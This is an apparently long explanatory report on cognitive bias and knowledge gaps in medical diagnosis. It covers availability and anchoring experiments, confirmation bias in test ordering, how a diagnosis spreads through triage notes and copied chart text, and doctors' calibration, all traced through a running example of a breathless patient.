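A week later, in what the researchers presented as a separate study, each resident judged a set of cases that included either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. The residents then diagnosed three new cases that resembled hepatitis and three that resembled inflammatory bowel disease, though none of the six patients had either. The table shows their average accuracy, grouped by which diseases they had studied and whether they had just seen a case of the disease that the new case resembled.

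| | Just after a look-alike case | No look-alike case |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had studied the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

After seeing a look-alike case, residents who had studied the relevant diseases were much more accurate than those who had not, and gave the misleading diagnosis half as often. Mamede and colleagues conclude that the teaching protected them against availability bias.

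The evidence that the teaching prevented errors is stronger than the evidence that it did so by blocking bias. If it worked specifically against bias, it should have helped more after a look-alike case than without one. It raised accuracy by 0.16 after a look-alike case and by 0.05 without one, but the difference between those gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The researchers put more weight on a comparison among residents they called "non-immunised", who scored 0.24 after a look-alike case and 0.41 otherwise. But the lower score was for diseases those residents had not studied and the higher one was for diseases they had, so the gap combines the effects of bias and teaching. Still, a two-hour lesson about particular diseases reduced errors a week later, without anyone reminding the residents to slow down or watch for bias.

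The same group also tested whether doctors who already have this knowledge are harder to mislead. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) showed look-alike cases to 62 residents in Rotterdam. They then tested the residents' knowledge by showing them findings one at a time, with at most two seconds to decide whether each belonged to a given disease. On the four cases that followed a look-alike, the more knowledgeable half gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.35 times, compared with 0.97 times for the other half. Without a look-alike beforehand, the averages were closer, at 0.52 and 0.61.

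The two halves had practised for about the same time, 3.5 and 3.3 years on average, and both spent about 79 seconds on each case that followed a look-alike. So neither general experience nor extra deliberation explains why one half did better. In the 2010 study, second-year residents were more easily misled than first-years, perhaps partly because an extra year of practice gives doctors more cases to be reminded of without necessarily teaching them what separates one disease from another.

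In 2024 Mamede and colleagues studied anchoring in an experiment that Dhaliwal describes in an accompanying editorial. They asked 68 residents at two Dutch university hospitals to recall the key features of six diseases, and a week later gave them a case of each to diagnose. Half of the cases contained a distracting finding. One patient, for example, was confused because of a lack of vitamin B12, but also had a family history of dementia. Residents who knew more of the diseases' distinguishing features did no better on cases without a distracting finding, but on cases with one they were less likely to choose the diagnosis it suggested.

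The residents took longer over the cases with a distracting finding and felt less confident about them, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. But the better-informed residents did not differ from the others in time or confidence, so they had not simply thought harder. By contrast, the students in Al Essa and colleagues' study read faster when a distracting finding came early. Those students were less experienced and had been told to hurry, and either could explain the difference. A misleading finding therefore does not always cause a doctor to settle on a diagnosis too early.

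The two Dutch experiments cannot prove that knowledge protected anyone, because the researchers did not decide which residents would have it. Residents who remember the features that distinguish similar diseases may also be better diagnosticians in other ways. The Brazilian trial helps with this problem because the researchers randomly chose which diseases each resident studied. The method also cannot isolate anchoring very precisely. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that a striking finding suggests a specific disease, and a doctor who then sticks with that disease may be seeking to confirm it.

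### Are these rival explanations?

In the Dutch experiments, residents with less knowledge did about as well as the others until something misled them, and residents with more knowledge mostly resisted being misled. This suggests that many errors need both a misleading cue and a lack of the knowledge that would expose it. For example, a history of heart failure brings heart failure to mind, and a doctor who doesn't know that clear lungs don't fit that diagnosis lacks a reason to drop it. The wrong diagnosis then arises from bias and survives because of the gap in knowledge. Mamede and colleagues suggest in the Rotterdam study that most errors come from this kind of interaction. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026) likewise lists biases and insufficient knowledge among the factors that interact to produce errors.

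One remaining disagreement is whether biases affect people regardless of expertise. *Clarifying the muddle*, a recent attempt to classify medical biases, notes that researchers typically describe them as universal in this sense. Mamede's results count against that for availability and anchoring, at least among residents. Dhaliwal goes further: "Heuristics turn into biases in the void of expertise." In his view, heuristics, the mental shortcuts behind fast judgments, serve a well-informed doctor very well.

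The experiments with disruptive patients are harder to explain this way. A patient's contempt does not suggest any particular disease, so it gives a well-informed doctor no false lead to recognise and reject. Perhaps it makes the doctor less able to recall what they know. Norman and colleagues could accept that, since they attribute errors to a lack of *access* to the right knowledge. But when Croskerry recommends stopping to check, he has in mind doctors who know a fact and fail to think of it when it matters. If "lack of access" covers such cases, the two sides agree about what happened and differ mainly about what to call it. They could settle more by testing doctors who demonstrably have the relevant knowledge and can recall it quickly, and counting how often a misleading cue still leads those doctors to the wrong diagnosis.

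Recent publications still disagree on this question. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency medicine residents, teaches that medical errors come largely from faults of cognition rather than lack of knowledge. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* tells medical teachers much the same. Both cite earlier work for this claim rather than new experiments. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, which Croskerry wrote with two colleagues, still treats heuristics and biases as fundamental to understanding diagnosis. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2025) object that research does not support the usual advice that emergency residents should correct their biases with analytical thinking. They argue that knowledge drives both fast and slow reasoning and determines when each goes wrong.

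*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, states that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure "to a comparable degree". That is more precise than the evidence allows. The experiments show that a misleading cue can cause errors and that specific knowledge can prevent them, but the researchers chose the cues and the cases, so the results don't show how often either happens in practice. Case reviews do examine practice, but the reviewers usually know the outcome when they judge the reasoning. If many errors require both a misleading cue and a gap in knowledge, bias and lack of knowledge may not have separate shares to measure.

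### A prompt or a fact

The two theories suggest different kinds of help for the breathless woman's doctor. If bias is the main problem, software could prompt the doctor to pause before deciding and consider what else might explain her symptoms. Réa-Neto and Vieira propose such pauses in intensive care, for example when a patient deteriorates or moves to another team. The clinician would ask whether the diagnosis still explains the course of the illness, whether any new evidence contradicts it, and whether a dangerous alternative needs ruling out. Réa-Neto and Vieira acknowledge that no controlled trial has shown that these pauses improve diagnosis.

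If missing knowledge is the main problem, the software should supply the facts that distinguish between the possible diagnoses. It could point out that her clear lungs and swollen calf fit a clot better than heart failure, and suggest the scan. Dhaliwal argues for this with the example of the patient who lacked vitamin B12. He writes that if he did not know which findings point to that condition, "no amount of analysis will get me to the right diagnosis", though a computer might.

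The evidence so far favours supplying facts, or at least including them in any prompt. Asking "what else could this be?" helps only a doctor who can think of a good answer. *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available*, Redelmeier and Ng's (2020) editorial on the Brazilian trial, contrasts the trial's success with discouraging results from generic prompts, debiasing workshops and computer support, so putting the facts on a screen may not be enough. The Brazilian residents had worked through the comparisons themselves a week earlier, which is different from reading a list at a patient's bedside. *Augmentation or erosion* predicts that AI will help most if it improves access to relevant knowledge and helps clinicians distinguish between competing diagnoses without giving them more to think about, but it reports finding no study that tests this directly.

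Software that supplies the facts can itself be misled. Schmidt and colleagues gave the cases from their five experiments to two versions of ChatGPT that are now well out of date. Look-alike cases earlier in the conversation did not affect the accuracy of the newer version, ChatGPT 4.0, which scored 0.75 with or without them. But its accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.25 when a distracting finding came at the beginning of a case. The residents' accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.39, although the model's overall pattern did not differ significantly from theirs. In one case, the patient had stomach cancer, but added details about years of taking anti-inflammatory painkillers and a father with a stomach ulcer pushed some answers towards an ulcer.

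Those details do make an ulcer more likely, and Norman makes the same point about distracting findings in general. It is hard for a doctor or a model to give them some weight without letting them outweigh the findings that point to cancer. A model that reads "known heart failure" in the breathless woman's chart faces the same problem as her doctor, even if nobody tells it what the doctor thinks.

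## How does a first hypothesis change the tests doctors order and the findings they see?

Before a colleague or program can judge the breathless woman's case, her doctor has decided what to ask her, which tests to order and what to write down. A belief that she has heart failure can affect all these decisions. The doctor may choose tests whose results would seem to support heart failure whatever was causing her breathlessness, read ambiguous results in its favour, and notice signs that fit it while missing others. The term "confirmation bias" can cover all three, but researchers have mostly studied them in different experiments, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

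### Tests that look like support

People usually test an idea by looking for something it predicts. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this the positive test strategy. It fails badly in a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and let them propose other sets of three to find out what the rule was. Someone who guesses "increasing by 2" will typically try 6, 8, 10 and similar sets, and the answer is always yes. But the rule is simply "increasing", and only a set that breaks the guess, such as 2, 4, 7, can reveal the mistake. (*Does an agreeable model make a clinician's error worse?* describes a version of this puzzle with chatbots.)

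Wason chose a rule that would make positive testing fail, but Klayman and Ha show that the strategy often works well elsewhere. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a doctor's rule for spotting it picks out 100 patients, 70 of them correctly. The rule then gives 30 false alarms among the 100 patients it picks out and misses 30 cases among the other 900. A positive test, which checks a patient the rule picks out, has a 30 per cent chance of finding an error, compared with about 3 per cent for checking one of the others. Positive tests are the better way to find errors whenever the condition is uncommon and the rule picks out about the right number of cases.

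A test's ability to distinguish one diagnosis from another matters more at the bedside. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments in which people trying to find out whether someone was an extrovert often asked what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts can answer that question too, and their answers sound much like those of extroverts. When more informative questions were available, people generally chose them, although they still preferred questions to which "yes" would support their hypothesis.

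The blood test for the hormone that a strained heart releases has the same weakness. Suppose the breathless woman's doctor again starts at 90 per cent for heart failure and 10 per cent for a clot, and can order either this test or a scan of the lung arteries. The likelihoods in this table are illustrative, not taken from studies.

| Result | How often, if heart failure is the cause | How often, if a clot is the cause | Probability of a clot afterwards |
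|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone high | 90% | 80% | 9% |
| Hormone normal | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Scan shows a clot | 3% | 90% | 77% |
| Scan shows no clot | 97% | 10% | 1% |

The woman's heart is weak in either case, so a high hormone level is nearly as common with a clot as with heart failure. A high level raises the odds of heart failure only from 9:1 to about 10:1 (a factor of 90/80), while a scan that shows a clot lowers them from 9:1 to 3:10 (a factor of 3/90). With these figures the hormone level would be high 89 per cent of the time, so the doctor would usually get a result that seemed to support heart failure but would learn almost nothing from it.

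Like the hormone test, a chest X-ray is a positive test of heart failure, since heart failure predicts fluid in the lungs. The X-ray is more useful because clear lungs would count against the diagnosis. A doctor can therefore look for what a hypothesis predicts and still test it properly, as long as the competing diagnosis predicts something different.

### How often do doctors search for confirmation?

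Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether psychiatrists would look for evidence against a wrong first diagnosis. They gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a written case about a 65-year-old man who had apparently taken an overdose of sleeping pills and described frequent sadness. The participants had to choose between severe depression and Alzheimer's disease. The correct diagnosis was Alzheimer's disease, but the researchers had written the case so that most people would choose depression, and 97 per cent of the psychiatrists did.

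Participants then saw one-line summaries of 12 further pieces of information, six for each diagnosis, and could read as many in full as they liked. The summaries supported the two diagnoses about equally, but the full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's disease and weak evidence for depression. Mendel and colleagues classed a search as confirmatory if the participant asked for more items supporting their first diagnosis than opposing it.

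| Type of search | Psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis | Students | Wrong final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | 10 (13%) | 70% | 19 (25%) | 63% |
| Balanced | 32 (43%) | 47% | 33 (44%) | 27% |
| Disconfirmatory | 33 (44%) | 27% | 23 (31%) | 26% |

Psychiatrists who searched for confirmation, asking for more evidence for their first diagnosis than against it, did much worse than the rest, but few psychiatrists did this. On average, they asked for 4.6 items of evidence against their first diagnosis and 3.8 for it. Only seven of the 31 psychiatrists who ended up with the wrong diagnosis had searched for confirmation, so this kind of search cannot explain most of the errors.

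It may not fully explain the other seven either. Mendel and colleagues did not assign people to a type of search, so a psychiatrist who knew less about dementia might have both asked for less evidence of it and been slower to recognise it. Less experienced psychiatrists did search for confirmation more often. Looking for opposing evidence also helped with this particular case because people's first diagnosis was nearly always wrong. Mendel and colleagues point out that the same habit could lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

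The summaries probably made a balanced search easier than it would be on a ward, because they named the alternative diagnosis and identified the items that supported it. The breathless woman's doctor has to think of a clot before asking about it, and may be under time pressure, which Mendel and colleagues expect to make confirmation bias more common. Doctors can also order tests late because of what other staff wrote in a triage note, as discussed in *How does a diagnosis gain authority as it passes from one clinician to the next?*

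### Weighing the same result differently

Doctors can disagree about what the same result means. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family physicians a simulated patient, a 60-year-old man whose chest had started to hurt when he lifted a washing machine. He thought he had pulled a muscle, but the pain also came on when he gardened and stopped when he rested. It was getting worse, and his father had had a heart attack. The physicians could not rule out a heart problem, so they needed to investigate it. Forty-seven diagnosed only a muscular problem, and 45 of those sent him home with painkillers.

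These 45 physicians had asked for less information than the others, an average of 16 items against 20. Only 37 per cent had requested an electrocardiogram, compared with 82 per cent of the others. They were more likely to have pressed on the patient's chest to see if the muscles were tender.

The researchers later took 52 of the physicians back through the case and asked how they had interpreted each piece of information. Those who had diagnosed a muscular problem interpreted the important findings correctly 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.9 per cent for the others. Several said that gardening was not hard enough work to bring on heart pain, or that a strained muscle would also feel better with rest. All of them knew that heart pain typically comes on with exertion, but they didn't count gardening as exertion.

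These interviews cannot show whether the diagnosis or the interpretation came first. A physician who thinks gardening is light work has a reason to diagnose a pulled muscle, so the interpretation may have produced the diagnosis. The physicians also gave their explanations after they had decided, so they may have been justifying the decision.

A later experiment dealt with this problem by steering doctors towards a first diagnosis and measuring how it affected their next judgments. In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues, 2012), 102 physicians read three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. In one case, a breathless patient had either heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each case opened with information that strongly favoured one diagnosis. The physicians then read several neutral findings, one at a time, and rated how strongly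 each favoured one diagnosis or the other.

To find out how doctors would rate the findings without a diagnosis in mind, the researchers had another 36 physicians rate them in random order, separate from the cases. Each finding's average rating was its neutral baseline. Distortion is the distance between a physician's rating and that baseline, counted as positive if it is towards the diagnosis the physician currently favours. If the baseline for a finding is 0 and a physician who leans towards heart failure rates it 2 points in favour of heart failure, the distortion is 2.

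A doctor who already thinks heart failure is likely should still think so after a neutral finding, but that belief should not normally change how strongly the finding itself supports heart failure. If it does, the doctor counts the first impression twice, once as the starting probability and again as part of the new evidence. The physicians double-counted in this way to a statistically significant extent, and did so more when they believed more strongly in the leading diagnosis. The effect was small, averaging 1.04 points on a 21-point scale among physicians with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 among the others.

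In the last case, the physicians also read findings that contradicted the opening information. The researchers used these same findings to steer other physicians towards the opposite diagnosis, so both groups saw the same evidence in different orders. Of the physicians who had initially leaned the way the researchers intended, 56 per cent still favoured the same diagnosis at the end. If order had made no difference, roughly half at most would have ended up favouring the diagnosis they started with, so 56 per cent suggests that order had a fairly modest effect. Physicians who distorted the evidence more were more likely to stay with their first diagnosis.

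The baseline is imperfect because the meaning of a finding can depend on the rest of the case. Pain on gardening is more worrying in a man whose knees prevent any other exercise, as they did in the 2009 case. Some of what the researchers measured as distortion could therefore be reasonable, although a neutral finding is unlikely to support whichever diagnosis is leading.

### Seeing signs that fit

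Doctors have to notice a finding, such as a swollen calf, before they can interpret it, and a first hypothesis may affect what they notice. *Believing is seeing* (Leblanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002) studied how a diagnostic hypothesis influences the interpretation of clinical features. In a 2001 study, the same three researchers showed medical students and residents textbook photographs of patients with diseases such as lupus. They first asked the participants how plausible a particular diagnosis was, which was sometimes the right one and sometimes a plausible alternative. According to *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli* (Hannah and Brooks, 2006), considering a diagnosis in this way shifted the probability of accepting it by 20 to 70 per cent and made the features that participants reported more likely to fit it.

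In the experiments in Leblanc's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (2000), participants identified signs in photographs or heart tracings after she had suggested a diagnosis. When she made the suggestion less or more credible, or later suggested a competing diagnosis, their conclusions changed a lot but the features they reported changed little. This makes it less likely that participants had settled on a diagnosis and then listed features only to justify it, since the features should then have changed with the conclusions. Leblanc infers that clinicians who have read a sign in one way seldom go back and read it in another.

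Experience does not remove the effect. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) gave expert and novice radiologists hard-to-read films with invented histories that suggested either a normal patient or bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways. The histories affected both the radiologists' diagnoses and the features they reported on the films.

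A suggested diagnosis can also help doctors notice findings that are present. Brooks, Leblanc and Norman (2000), in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, found that experts and students often missed clearly visible key features in photographs. Both groups reported more of these features when they had the correct diagnosis in mind, and describing the features to them raised their diagnostic accuracy by about 20 per cent. A doctor who suspects a clot is more likely to notice that one calf is larger than the other, which is a good reason to have a hypothesis before examining a patient.

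A wrong suggestion may not change where doctors look. In the eye-tracking experiment *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, residents spent about the same time on information relevant to the incorrect diagnosis whether the suggested diagnosis was right or wrong. They took longer over cases with a wrong suggestion, so they may have sensed that something did not fit. Perhaps a suggestion affects how doctors interpret a finding more than whether they look at it.

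### What reaches an adviser

Suppose the breathless woman's doctor now asks a colleague, "She has known heart failure, breathlessness, leg swelling and a raised hormone level. Does that support another episode?" Each detail may be accurate, but the doctor chose a blood test whose result would probably be high anyway, and "leg swelling" leaves out that only one calf is swollen. The doctor also does not mention the clear X-ray, having decided that fluid can take time to show. Even a colleague with no wish to please anyone could reasonably answer yes.

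The doctor's wording adds another difficulty because it requests support for heart failure. In the experiments with photographs, considering one named diagnosis made people favour it. Hannah and Brooks found the same effect, though smaller, with drawings of imaginary animals that had clear features and explicit classification rules. Leaving "heart failure" out of the question would remove that prompt, but the adviser would still rely on findings that the doctor selected and described while believing in heart failure. To get the missing information, the adviser would have to ask whether both legs are swollen and what the X-ray showed, or examine the patient.

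## How does a diagnosis gain authority as it passes from one clinician to the next?

When the emergency doctor asks a colleague for advice, the colleague knows whose opinion they are judging. The ward doctor who takes over the breathless woman's care that evening may not, because nothing in her chart shows that all four mentions of heart failure originated with the ambulance crew. This diagnostic momentum can build up without any one person making a serious mistake.

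### How a guess turns into a fact

The ambulance crew hear about her weak heart and report "probably her heart failure again". The triage nurse, who has only a short field to fill in, types "SOB/CHF", for shortness of breath and congestive heart failure. This leaves out the "probably" and the crew's reason, which was mainly her history. The emergency doctor reads the entry before meeting her and takes it as something a colleague has established, like her pulse or temperature. The doctor then writes "acute heart failure" in the notes, and the same diagnosis appears on the admission form. When the ward doctor opens the chart, the crew, the nurse and the emergency doctor appear to agree.

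Sometimes the reasons for a diagnosis never reach the record. According to *Diagnostic information in GP referral letters to a memory clinic* (2025), general practitioners' letters to one Dutch clinic ranged from nearly empty to very informative. A doctor who receives a diagnosis without reasons may judge it by who made it. *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* (2026) describes a patient given high-dose steroids for a suspected autoimmune nerve disorder. It argues that clinicians trust earlier specialist investigations, so even a specialist's tentative diagnosis is likely to gain acceptance as it is passed on.

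### A natural experiment with triage notes

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examines a situation almost identical to the breathless woman's. It covers 108,019 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath, drawn from the 2011 to 2018 records of 104 American hospitals and clinics for military veterans. Before the doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. That entry mentioned heart failure in 4,392 visits (4.1 per cent). Every patient already had a diagnosis of heart failure, so the mention added nothing to what the doctor could learn from the patient's history.

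The results in the table are adjusted for differences between the patients. The tests for a clot were a blood test, two kinds of lung scan and an ultrasound of the legs.

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Tested for the hormone that a strained heart releases | 78.0% | 71.1% |
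| Lung clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days, including at the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. In the unadjusted counts, when the note mentioned heart failure, doctors found two of 43 clots at the visit, compared with 231 of 1,081 when it did not.

This is a natural experiment because neither the researchers nor the doctors they studied decided which patients got which note. Ly and colleagues also compared visits to the same doctor, so the results do not simply reflect cautious doctors working alongside nurses who write vague notes. Their main argument rests on the last row. If nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly in patients who were unlikely to have a clot, those patients should have turned out to have clots less often than the others, but they had them about as often.

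But the patients whose notes mentioned heart failure differed from the others. In the previous year, 44 per cent of them had been in hospital for it, compared with 26 per cent of the others, and they were less likely to have a racing heart, which is one of the signs of a clot. Adjusting for these and other differences reduced the gap in testing only from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points, but the records lacked some of the most useful clues, such as whether the patient was coughing blood or had signs of a clot in the leg. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart trouble had come back, in which case the doctor could have been responding to the patient rather than to the note.

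The 30-day figures are uncertain because there were few clots. The true risk among patients whose notes mentioned heart failure could have been anywhere from about a fifth lower than among the others to a third higher. Ly and colleagues also assume that any clot found within 30 days was already there at the visit, but some may have formed later, in which case the diagnosis was not late. Still, even a risk one fifth lower would only weakly justify testing a third fewer patients.

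Doctors missed nearly four out of five of these clots at the visit even when there was no mention of heart failure. Ly and colleagues accept that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes, and they do not know whether the delays harmed anyone. Nearly all the patients were men, and their average age was 72.

### Giving doctors a wrong diagnosis on purpose

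Earlier research on anchoring had mostly used numbers as anchors. For example, *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, by Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, found that 124 clinicians and trainees anchored on a value from a prior assessment, whatever their level of training. When two critics pointed out this reliance on numbers, Ly and Song (2023) agreed in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* that controlled experiments with a diagnosis as the anchor would be useful.

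In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) asked medical students and physicians in Basel to assess a computerised mannequin that was having a heart attack. The patient said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness, and the doctor had sent him in urgently. One group heard that the doctor had called it simply an emergency, another that he had called it a heart attack, and a third that he had called it a pulmonary embolism, which was wrong. The patient's other answers followed the same script in every group, and participants who heard the wrong diagnosis got five minutes instead of four.

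| Participants who reached the correct diagnosis | Heard no diagnosis | Heard the correct one | Heard the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 students | 92% | 94% | 27% |
| 44 physicians | 95% | Not tested | 65% |

These effects are large, especially since the researchers gave credit to anyone who mentioned a heart attack even as one possibility. Among those who heard the wrong diagnosis, 60 per cent of the students and 26 per cent of the physicians gave it as their own. Students in this group did better if they asked what the pain felt like and where it spread. But students who had shown on a questionnaire that they knew these symptoms were typical of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them, which is the kind of lapse Croskerry has in mind.

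Of the physicians who heard the wrong diagnosis, 91 per cent either recognised the heart attack or ordered the full heart tracing that would probably have revealed it, so their decisions were safer than their diagnoses suggest. The researchers stopped the physicians' part of the trial early, with 44 participants instead of about 80, because the difference was already clear. Small trials that stop for this reason tend to exaggerate the effect.

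Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic*, found no such drop in accuracy. They analysed the answers of 39 Dutch medical interns, each of whom read six referral letters. Average accuracy was 0.57 for the two letters that suggested the correct diagnosis, 0.51 for the two that suggested a wrong one and 0.46 for the two that gave only the main complaint. These differences were not statistically significant. The interns did list fewer alternatives when the letter suggested a diagnosis, whether right (1.52) or wrong (1.42), than when it did not (1.85).

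A wrong diagnosis probably does more damage when the next clinician still has to collect the evidence, as the breathless woman's emergency doctor did. The letters supplied the findings, whereas the participants in Basel had a few minutes to decide what to ask. This difference may explain the results better than Staal and colleagues' suggestion that inexperienced doctors are harder to mislead because they reason more analytically. The Basel results make that suggestion unlikely, since the students there were misled far more often than the physicians.

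Colleagues also pass on impressions by word of mouth. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* (Wesevich, Langan and colleagues, 2024), 169 residents and medical students listened to recorded handoffs, the briefings doctors give when they transfer a patient to someone else. Some versions included disparaging remarks, such as calling a patient "grouchy", and others gave the same information neutrally. Listeners had less positive attitudes towards the patients after the disparaging versions. When the remarks blamed the patient, listeners correctly answered a question about the patient's care 77 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent after the neutral version. The experiment did not test diagnosis, but a clinician who absorbs a colleague's opinion and forgets a clinical detail may pass on a label without the evidence for it.

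### Following a label is often right

A doctor who ignored every earlier diagnosis would lose a lot of good information. The Basel students who heard the correct diagnosis were as accurate as those who heard none, and typically needed five questions instead of seven. In the Dutch experiment, six of 12 interns recognised a twisted ovary when the letter suggested it, compared with two of 12 when it did not. Staal and colleagues think the suggestion may have made up for a gap in knowledge. But on two of the other letters, interns were less accurate with a correct suggestion, and with so few interns per letter, all of these differences could be due to chance.

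Suggestions can also widen a doctor's search. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) cites three studies in which family physicians diagnosed more accurately when they received a list of possible diagnoses at the start. Such a list, which might contain about 20 conditions, brings alternatives to mind, whereas a triage note that names only heart failure draws attention away from them.

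Emergency diagnoses also usually match the diagnosis made later on the ward. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients whom a Swiss emergency department admitted to medical wards and found no discrepancy between the two diagnoses in 89.9 per cent of cases, although this includes patients whose true diagnosis nobody could reasonably have identified on arrival. The figure depends heavily on the method. *Diagnostic consistency between admission and discharge of pediatric cases* compared the admission and discharge codes that a Chinese hospital recorded for 5,381 children and found that 49.2 per cent did not match.

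Agreement between the two diagnoses is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the ward doctors may have adopted the emergency doctor's diagnosis. In *The discrepancy between admission and discharge diagnoses* (2021), a study of 537 patients, the emergency doctor's diagnosis conflicted with the admitting doctor's in 19.4 per cent of cases, while the admitting doctor's conflicted with the discharge diagnosis in only 3.4 per cent. The admitting doctors may usually have been right, or their diagnoses may have become harder to question. In nearly half the cases, the same doctor made the admission and discharge diagnoses, which would also keep the second figure low.

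Passing patients between doctors also does not seem to be dangerous in general. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,136 emergency visits in Quebec that ended in admission. About half involved a handoff between emergency physicians. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital was 11 per cent higher with a handoff, but the plausible range ran from 6 per cent lower to 30 per cent higher. The study did not record diagnostic errors, and a new doctor can correct a mistake as well as inherit it, so the average could combine harm in some cases with benefit in others.

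### One judgment, counted four times

The ward doctor should therefore give the ambulance crew's guess some weight, but count it only once, however often it reappears. How much weight it deserves depends on how well crews can tell heart failure from a clot. If they write "heart failure" for every breathless patient with a weak heart, the entry adds nothing for a doctor who already knows this patient's history. But if, among patients with her history, they write it for 80 per cent of those whose breathlessness comes from heart failure and 40 per cent of those with a clot, their guess doubles the odds of heart failure relative to a clot.

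Her history, swollen calf and clear X-ray put the odds of heart failure against a clot at 9:18 without the crew's guess. The crew examined neither her calf nor the X-ray, so we can suppose that their guess is independent of both.

| How the ward doctor treats the four entries | Odds of heart failure against a clot | Probability of a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 9:18 | 67% |
| Counts one judgment | 18:18 | 50% |
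| Counts four separate judgments | 144:18 | 11% |

Counting the guess four times multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 2, which almost cancels the effect of the calf and the X-ray. The doctor in the last row hasn't anchored in the strict sense, because both findings received their full weight, but has mistakenly treated one opinion as four. A later entry deserves some extra weight if its writer examined the woman and might have disagreed, and *When is a second opinion worth having?* explains how much.

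Electronic records make it hard to tell how many people have formed a judgment. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of text that residents had copied from elsewhere in the chart rose from 42 to 56 per cent, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18 to 9 per cent. A reviewer checked 173 of the residents' notes from 2022 against test results, orders and other records. In 86 per cent of these notes, the copied text contained at least one error. One note still included the phrase "No new imaging", first written two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the last 24 hours.

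Most of the errors were omissions, and the study did not establish whether any led to a wrong diagnosis. Clinicians who took part in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025) admitted that they sometimes forgot to update what they had copied, especially when busy. Language models that read such records may pick up the same errors. They can also anchor on the main complaint or defer to a cited source, as *Why do language models accept a diagnosis suggested to them?* describes.

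In 18 of the notes that Grattan and colleagues checked, the whole physical examination came from another author. If the ward doctor copies the emergency doctor's examination of the breathless woman, her chart will contain two examinations with no mention of a swollen calf, though only one doctor has examined her.

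## How well does doctors' confidence match their accuracy?

The emergency doctor wrote "acute heart failure" in the breathless woman's notes without a question mark. The ward doctor can't check every entry from scratch, and may take a colleague's certainty as a sign that the diagnosis is right. The emergency doctor relies on that certainty too, because a doctor who feels sure has little reason to order a scan or ask for help. Both depend on the emergency doctor's calibration, which is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right.

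### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers ask people how sure they are of each answer, group the answers by stated confidence, and calculate the share of correct answers in each group. Cassam (2017), in *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge*, cites multiple-choice experiments in which people who said they were 100 per cent sure were right 80 per cent of the time, and those who said they were 90 per cent sure were right 70 per cent of the time. The table applies those two figures to an invented doctor who makes 100 diagnoses, and its other numbers are made up.

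| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 100% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

This doctor's confidence averages 83 per cent, but she is right 70 per cent of the time, so she is overconfident by 13 points. Her confidence is also a poor guide to which of her diagnoses are correct, since it averages 84 per cent when she is right and 80 per cent when she is wrong. A doctor can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If she were 70 per cent sure of every diagnosis, the 13-point gap would disappear, but she could not use her confidence to decide which diagnoses to check.

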